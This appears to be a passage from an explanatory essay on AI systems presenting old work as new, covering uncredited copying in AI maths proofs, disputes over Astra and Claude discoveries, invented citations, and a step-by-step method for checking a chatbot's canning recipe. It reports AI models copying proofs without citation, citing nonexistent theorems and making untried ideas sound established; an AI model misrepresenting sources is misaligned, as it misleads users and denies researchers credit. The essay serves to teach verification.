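Three of the systems solved a problem set by Richard Schwartz, each by adapting his published proof of a related problem. One copied parts of his paper line by line without citing it, including his invented terms and the letters he used as labels. Another used his arguments and labels but cited two other people's papers instead of his. One referee, evidently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. The third cited him only as background to a different part of the proof. The referees accepted the mathematics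 in all three, but Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would have flagged such copying as plagiarism if a person had done it.

The referees were less certain about a solution's source when the wording didn't reveal it. Two solutions to another problem resembled work by the mathematician Turetsky, and one of his paper titles shared keywords with the problem. A referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the system had been exposed to the paper, but could not confirm it.

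Missing a precedent can also weaken the mathematics. One solution to a probability problem relied on a condition that was a case of a well-known conjecture, but the system didn't make the connection. If it had, it could have found a published theorem that would have settled further cases. The referees still judged part of that solution new, and three of them were impressed by a correct solution to a different problem that took a different route from the human solution. So specialists can recognise novelty as well as copying, at least when they know the area and have been asked to look.

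Models also cite precedents that don't exist. In the February tests, one answer attributed its result to a nonexistent paper. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem practically equivalent to the problem it had been given and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

### Ten proofs from Astra

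On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its unreleased model Astra. It said in its press release that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that several mathematicians objected within days.

One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but the argument appears in the proof as if it were new. Miller says OpenAI is deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others" and that this suggests research misconduct.

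Another result concerns groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way. Astra's proof gives a group that they can't approximate this way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned until he read the proof as carefully as he would a human's. He and some colleagues found that its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still calls the result creative. Fournier-Facio blames the publicity more than the paper, because he thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the earlier ideas.

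OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the results' correctness and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. It said it would make small updates to the paper, and it has corrected the press release.

The objections are about credit and novelty, not whether the results are true. On the evidence reported, Miller is right that his argument should have been cited, but that doesn't show that anyone left the citation out on purpose. The result about groups seems to be a new combination, but the two papers it draws on contradict OpenAI's claim that there had been no recent progress.

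### An enzyme that a laboratory already knew

The next dispute was harder to judge because the earlier work had not been published. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents running on its model Claude had discovered a group of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five examples and told them to search databases of billions of gene sequences. The scientists said the AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

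Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had used Claude for his work and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. He and his colleagues had also analysed the 2022 experiment that the agents used as evidence, and had told Claude what they found. He fears that Anthropic trained later models on this material. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article in the Irish Times, sets out both sides.

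Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biologists can't see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. It considers Claude's key contribution to be identifying an array of RNA molecules and a protein that go with the enzyme. Mestre says his group had found both more than a year earlier.

There is good evidence that the enzymes were already known. The New York Times saw messages and figures documenting Mestre's research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, says that many people in the field knew about them. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent that covers them. But no evidence establishes that Claude or Anthropic used the Copenhagen group's unpublished work, and Mestre says he can't be sure. He finds the overlap striking and doubts that the agents could have found such rare enzymes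 so quickly, but he accepts that coincidences happen when everyone in a field is doing similar work.

Examining what the agents did might narrow down the possibilities, but Anthropic has not published the exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how far its scientists guided the search. Even complete logs wouldn't show what the model had learned in training, a limit they would share with Aletheia's. Anthropic's records of its training data could show that, but outsiders would need permission to inspect them.

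### Using a model to look for precedents

Since models are good at finding forgotten papers, they could also check whether a result is new. About 100 Erdős problems moved to the "solved" column with AI help between October 2025 and February 2026, and most of that help was a kind of literature search. The organisers of First Proof dropped two candidate problems for the second round after trying them on models. In one case, the model immediately reduced the problem to a published result. In the other, a search with a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly, and the author asked to withdraw the problem. Both authors had solved their problems without knowing that the answers followed from existing work.

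The same checks also miss things. The February tests didn't alert Hairer to his own web page before the questions went out. Some of the systems in the second round tried to check their own citations, and Abouzaid and colleagues still saw many failures. These cases don't give a general error rate, but they do show why finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding a match. If b is the share of such results that somebody has already found, and s is the chance that a search will turn up the earlier work when it exists, then after a search finds nothing

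chance that the result is old anyway = b × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − b × s)

Four of the eight solutions that Aletheia seemed to have worked out on its own turned out to be old, so the share of apparently new results that are old (b) might be about half. If a search finds 80 per cent of precedents, a result for which it finds none has a 17 per cent chance of being old. If the search finds only half of precedents, the chance is 33 per cent.

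### From theorems to tomatoes

The way people chose the problems in these cases makes rediscovery look much more common than it is in ordinary use. Suppose that out of 10,000 questions, 9,900 have well-known answers, 50 have answers that somebody once published but everyone has forgotten, and 50 have no known answer. Questions with forgotten answers make up 0.5 per cent of the total. If we remove every question with a well-known answer, which is roughly what Bloom does when he marks a problem as solved, they make up half of what remains. Nobody has filtered the gardener's questions about tomatoes this way, so a sound answer will usually be something that many growers already know.

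When a chatbot does give her an unusual tip, a specialist would find it harder to trace than a theorem. Growers seldom write down what they do, so a search would miss much of it. If half of all such tips have been tried before and a search finds only 30 per cent of those, a tip that seems new still has a 41 per cent chance of being old. It would also be unclear what counts as the same tip, such as whether a farmer who once sprayed whey on his vines had already tried the gardener's milk. With Problem 397, the two halves of the equation make it clear that the Chinese test contained the same problem.

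Missing a precedent also matters more in gardening than in mathematics. A mathematician who overlooks an old proof fails to give someone credit, but the theorem is still true. An old trial of a gardening tip would be evidence about whether the tip works, and might show that people stopped using it, as doctors eventually did with bromide.

Several of the overlaps came to light because the earlier researcher saw the new work. Van Doorn recognised his construction, Schwartz his labels and Mestre his enzymes. They saw the results because the companies and researchers had published them or asked experts to review them. A chatbot gives the gardener her schedule in a private conversation, so a retired grower who tried the same schedule decades ago and lost his crop would never see it.

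## Can ordinary users tell, and what can they check?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the gardener's problem, though one would be easy to design. Researchers could show people crop-rotation answers and milk-and-coffee answers in matching prose and ask which ones repeat common practice. The existing evidence is indirect, mostly about whether people can recognise machine-written text or spot a wrong answer, and it suggests that most people would do badly.

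*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) comes closest to testing whether users can tell established practice from new combinations. It collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people who read news items written either by humans or by one of six language models. The readers could not reliably tell which were which, even when the model was small. Since both people and models can repeat old stories or make up new ones, identifying who wrote a text is a different task from recognising new content, which the study didn't test. The result does suggest that users can't rely on the prose to sound different.

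### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. The poll had a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Mishra (2026) reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 45 per cent thought it was "looking up the exact answer in a database" and 21 per cent thought it followed a script of prewritten responses. Another 6 per cent thought a human in the background wrote each answer. Twenty-eight per cent chose the correct option, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Regular users did no better, with 44 per cent choosing the database.

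The database option is partly right for a chatbot that searches the web before answering. The poll doesn't show how this belief affects what people do. Mishra thinks it leads them to trust answers too much, which is plausible, but his figures don't test it.

Someone who believes that the program only looks things up would find it hard to notice a new combination, because they would assume that somebody had already written down every answer it gives. A gardener who believes this might wonder whether the milk-and-coffee schedule is any good, but not whether it is new. If she asked something very unusual and got a fluent reply, she might even conclude that plenty of people had asked it before. Knowing that the program predicts words would protect her from this mistake, but it wouldn't help her tell established advice from new combinations, because the program produced both the crop-rotation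 advice and the milk-and-coffee schedule by predicting words.

In a small interview study, *Beyond Tools* (2025), two heavy chatbot users instead saw chatbots as "average and general decision-makers". One of them, who felt he understood social situations less well than most people, relied on a chatbot for social decisions because he expected its vast training data to give him at least an average person's response. That expectation is reasonable for a common situation, but for a rare one the training data may contain too few responses to average.

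### Clues that disappear

When a gardener writes "I tried this on my balcony and lost two plants", readers can see that the advice rests on one person's experience. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined Reddit Answers, a tool that builds replies from Reddit users' comments. Words like "I" and "my" made up 3.3 per cent of the tokens in the comments the tool quoted, but only 0.06 per cent of those in its replies. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 also used far fewer of these words than the comments did. Summaries naturally use "I" less often, and a pronoun count would miss phrases such as "one user tried this". But without such a phrase, a claim based on only a few people's experience reads like general knowledge.

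A model can also present a new combination as someone else's work. Adam Gallagher, who founded the recipe website Inspired Taste, says that people who search for his hummus can get a mixture of several sites' recipes, presented as his popular version. He calls these "Frankenstein recipes" in WSKG's *Adam Gallagher of food blog Inspired Taste discusses the dangers* (2026). He is losing visitors to chatbots and gives no figures, so his account isn't evidence of how often this happens. But a cook who got one of these recipes would have been wrongly told that it was tested in his kitchen.

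Experienced cooks may notice other clues. In Food Republic's *Don't Be Fooled*, the recipe developer Marissa Stevens looks for vague directions and impossible times, such as onions that caramelise in ten minutes. Her advice helps people avoid bad recipes, but a careless human could make the same mistakes, and a new combination can have sensible timings.

### How confident users are, and how confident they should be

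The best evidence on how people judge chatbots' answers comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 Americans how GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answered exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, which the participants never saw.

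The comparison used a measure called AUC. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, AUC is the chance that the person or model gave the right one more confidence, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

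Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. In a second experiment, AUC was not really different between long explanations (0.54) and bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" (0.57). A chatbot could easily add three paragraphs about fungi and nitrogen to the milk-and-coffee schedule, and they would probably make it seem more convincing.

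These models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of 2026. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found something similar on a different task, in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation much affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

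The evidence is mixed on whether people who know the subject do much better. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear advantage for participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly. Few of those participants were experts, however, and for a typical topic they expected to get between 30 and 45 per cent of the questions right. Loth and colleagues found that people who claimed more expertise judged news items more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation between people. Both studies relied on people's own assessments of their knowledge.

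Experienced growers have an advantage that neither study measured. They know what other growers do, so they may notice that they have never heard of anyone spraying milk and spreading coffee grounds on the same evening. Most gardening practices are unfamiliar to a beginner, so this one wouldn't stand out. But the knowledge has to cover the practice in question. The man who replaced his salt with bromide did so despite having studied nutrition at college.

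### Asking the chatbot to check itself

Clear Spark Digital, a marketing firm, surveyed 2,127 American adults in April 2026 and reports that 41 per cent of AI users check an answer by asking the same program again. This isn't an independent check. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared in the conversation as their own than when the user had supplied it, and that the extra confidence didn't reflect better answers.

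The wording of the question matters too. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference, all published after the models' training. He asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in ordinary language, whether each question had already been studied. He also made them answer yes or no, using the papers they had found for the ordinary reply. GPT-6 Astra's yes-or-no answers correctly identified 98 per cent of the questions as unstudied, but only 8 per cent of its ordinary replies stated this plainly. For the other five models, the gap was 30 to 62 percentage points.

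The models mostly hedged. One ordinary reply from GPT-6 Sol began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When a question really had been studied, and the paper that answered it was available, 88 to 100 per cent of replies clearly confirmed this. So the main error was making new things sound established, which might lead a researcher to give up a good project. For someone about to act on advice, this error is more dangerous than the reverse, because it makes an untried idea sound tested.

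Closely related work seems to cause much of the hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged replies fell from 61 to 33 per cent. The gardener's schedule has plenty of closely related work, since many pages discuss milk and many discuss coffee grounds. If she asks whether it is an established method, she may well be told that gardeners have long used both, which is true but doesn't answer her question. She would do better to start a new conversation and ask for a yes or no on whether anyone has published results for the two together. This advice is still a guess, because the evidence comes from research questions, mostly about machine learning, and far less is published about gardening.

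### Links, hedges and labels

A linked page may not support the sentence next to the link. Zyskind examined claims in model answers that a paper had answered a research question or come within one important detail of doing so. For the new questions, 34 of 43 such claims (79 per cent) were wrong. These claims are narrow and difficult, so that rate can't be applied to links in general. An ordinary link for the boiling point of water is probably fine. But the gardener needs to check a claim of the difficult kind, that somebody has already tried nearly the same thing. The models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims when asked to check each paper separately, usually with its full text.

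Few people open the links. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), the highest click rate on references was about 12 per cent, among ChatGPT's users. Satisfaction stayed high on nearly all the systems, even some whose references were less accurate. Showing the evidence more prominently may not change this much. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim to its evidence in scholarly papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model's text did not change significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

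Hedging words help if they match the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the model's wording matched how sure it was. People then distinguished right from wrong answers better, though they didn't choose more right answers themselves, because they had no better answer to offer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that current models are too confident on average, which is a reason to doubt that their hedges would match.

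A hedge also has to be clear. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of statements before and after reading a model's response. Most of the ways models objected to false statements did not reliably persuade readers that the statements were false. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people who got sources along with wording that matched the model's confidence were the most satisfied that they had enough information, though people can feel well informed and still be wrong.

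A label could separate what the program found in a source from what it inferred. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) proposes a related label that counts the verified claims in a text and might read "5/5 Claims Verified". The milk-and-coffee schedule could still get a perfect score, because the answer may never state the one doubtful claim, that the two treatments work well together. A more useful label would read "no source found for using these together". Developers could build that for answers based on a web search, but for answers from the model's weights they would need something like OLMoTrace, which works only where the training text is open.

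### Checking a recipe for canned peaches

Until such labels exist, users have to do the check themselves. Home canning is a good example because laboratories have tested many of its recipes and a cook can't see when one has gone wrong. Canning means sealing food in jars and heating them so that the food keeps at room temperature. The main danger is botulism, a rare but sometimes fatal illness. Food Safety News' *Home canning season is here* (2026) explains that most fruit is acidic enough for a boiling water bath, whereas low-acid food needs a pressure canner, which gets hot enough to destroy botulism spores. The botulism toxin can't be seen, smelled or tasted, and a tiny amount can kill, according to Ohio State University's *Safe at home*.

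Family tradition is little help in detecting such a rare danger. Suppose one jar in 10,000 prepared by some old method is poisonous, and a family opens 50 jars a year. After 75 years, the family would still have a 69 per cent chance of never having opened a poisonous jar. North Dakota State University's public advice service, NDSU Extension, warns against copying great-grandparents' methods just because they came to no harm.

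The warnings now cover chatbots too. In Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026), food safety specialist Christi Evans tells readers not to be "fooled by AI-generated information", but she gives no figures on how often it is unsafe.

Suppose a chatbot gives a cook the following recipe, which nobody should use. She packs white peaches and chopped fresh chilli into large jars with syrup and a splash of 4 per cent vinegar. She processes the jars in boiling water for the usual time for peaches, and ties a ribbon round each one. The chatbot adds that if the lid pops as it cools, the jar is safe. She can check the recipe in five steps:

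1. Split it into separate claims, including the unstated ones.
2. Look for two sources for each claim that didn't copy each other.
3. Put the whole procedure next to a laboratory-tested recipe for the nearest food.
4. Mark every difference, including anything the chatbot left out.
5. Decide which differences need a test.

The chatbot states only the claim about the lid outright. Its instructions imply the others: that peaches can go in a boiling water bath, that white peaches behave like yellow ones, that chilli changes only the flavour, that weak vinegar will do, and that a larger jar needs no extra time.

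For the second step, she will easily find several university pages saying that fruit can go in a boiling water bath. But many of them send readers to the same two places, the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the National Center for Home Food Preservation, so their agreement may come from one set of tests. She should count those pages as one source, though one set of good tests is better evidence than many opinions. Popularity can be badly misleading. Recipes for cakes baked and sealed in jars have circulated for decades, yet Flavia reports in *3 Homemade Jar Gifts Extension Experts Say to Skip* that studies at two universities could not produce a safe canned bread recipe for home cooks.

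That is why she also needs the third step. According to Illinois Extension's *Credible Food Preservation Resources*, "scientifically tested" means that experts have tested the product in a laboratory to make sure the recipe and process prevent bacterial growth and the food is safe to store at room temperature. The Mississippi State University Extension Service explains that such a recipe fixes the amount of each ingredient, the jar size, and the processing time and temperature. She should open the recipe on the USDA's or the National Center's own site, since a chatbot might put their name on a mixture of recipes, much as Gallagher says happens with his hummus.

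Suppose the nearest tested recipe is for yellow peaches in syrup, in smaller jars. The Calhoun Journal warns about two of the differences, the white peaches and the chilli. Ohio State University covers the vinegar, and Oklahoma State University Extension covers the jar size. NewsBreak's *4 Home Canning Shortcuts to Skip, From Open-Kettle to Dishwasher* notes that a jar's lid can pop and seal even if the jar never went through a canner.

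| Chatbot's recipe | Tested recipe | What the guidance says | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White peaches | Yellow peaches | White peaches are low in acid, so recipes for yellow ones are unsafe for them | Reject |
| Chopped fresh chilli | No chilli | Peppers can reduce the acid enough to make the product unsafe | Needs a test |
| 4 per cent vinegar | No vinegar | Only 5 per cent vinegar is safe for canning | Reject |
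| Large jars | Smaller jars | Jar size can affect safety | Needs a test |
| A popping lid shows the jar is safe | Full processing | A lid can pop on an unprocessed jar | Ignore |
| Ribbon | No ribbon | Nothing, as it goes on after processing | Harmless |

A difference needs testing if it could affect the acid or the heat inside the sealed jar. The cook can't run that test at home, and tasting the peaches to check would be dangerous. Illinois Extension tells readers to make no changes or substitutions, and to ask a local office if they have questions about one. Even if an expert approved adding chilli to yellow peaches, that wouldn't make it safe with white ones, because adding chilli and switching to white peaches both reduce the acid.

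She doesn't need a test if she cans yellow peaches exactly as the tested recipe says and adds the chilli when she opens the jar. If she wants the chatbot's version, she can keep it in the freezer instead of on a shelf.

### What the check costs and where it fails

Checking every claim could take an evening. With canning, it is much quicker to start from the tested recipe and ignore the chatbot's. The main drawback is that she gives up a new idea that might have been delicious. The chatbot can still help with other parts of the job. In *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2024) tried chatbots on safety plans for small food businesses and found them flawed but time-saving "when used knowingly".

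The check works much less well without a laboratory. The gardener can split her schedule into claims and find separate sources for the milk and the coffee grounds, but she will find no tested schedule to compare with hers. She will at least learn that the combination is probably untried, and she can try it on two plants she wouldn't mind losing.

It also depends on the user noticing what matters. A cook who doesn't know that peaches differ in acidity may see "peaches" in both recipes and notice no difference. She may also have trouble finding out which recipes count as tested. Oklahoma State University Extension lists Ball, the canning-jar brand, among its science- and research-based sources. But in The Counter's *Can canners still trust the Ball Blue Book*, extension staff in Iowa said they couldn't vouch for Ball's recipes because the company hadn't given them enough of its research data,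 which the cook hasn't seen either. The staff weren't claiming that the recipes were unsafe.
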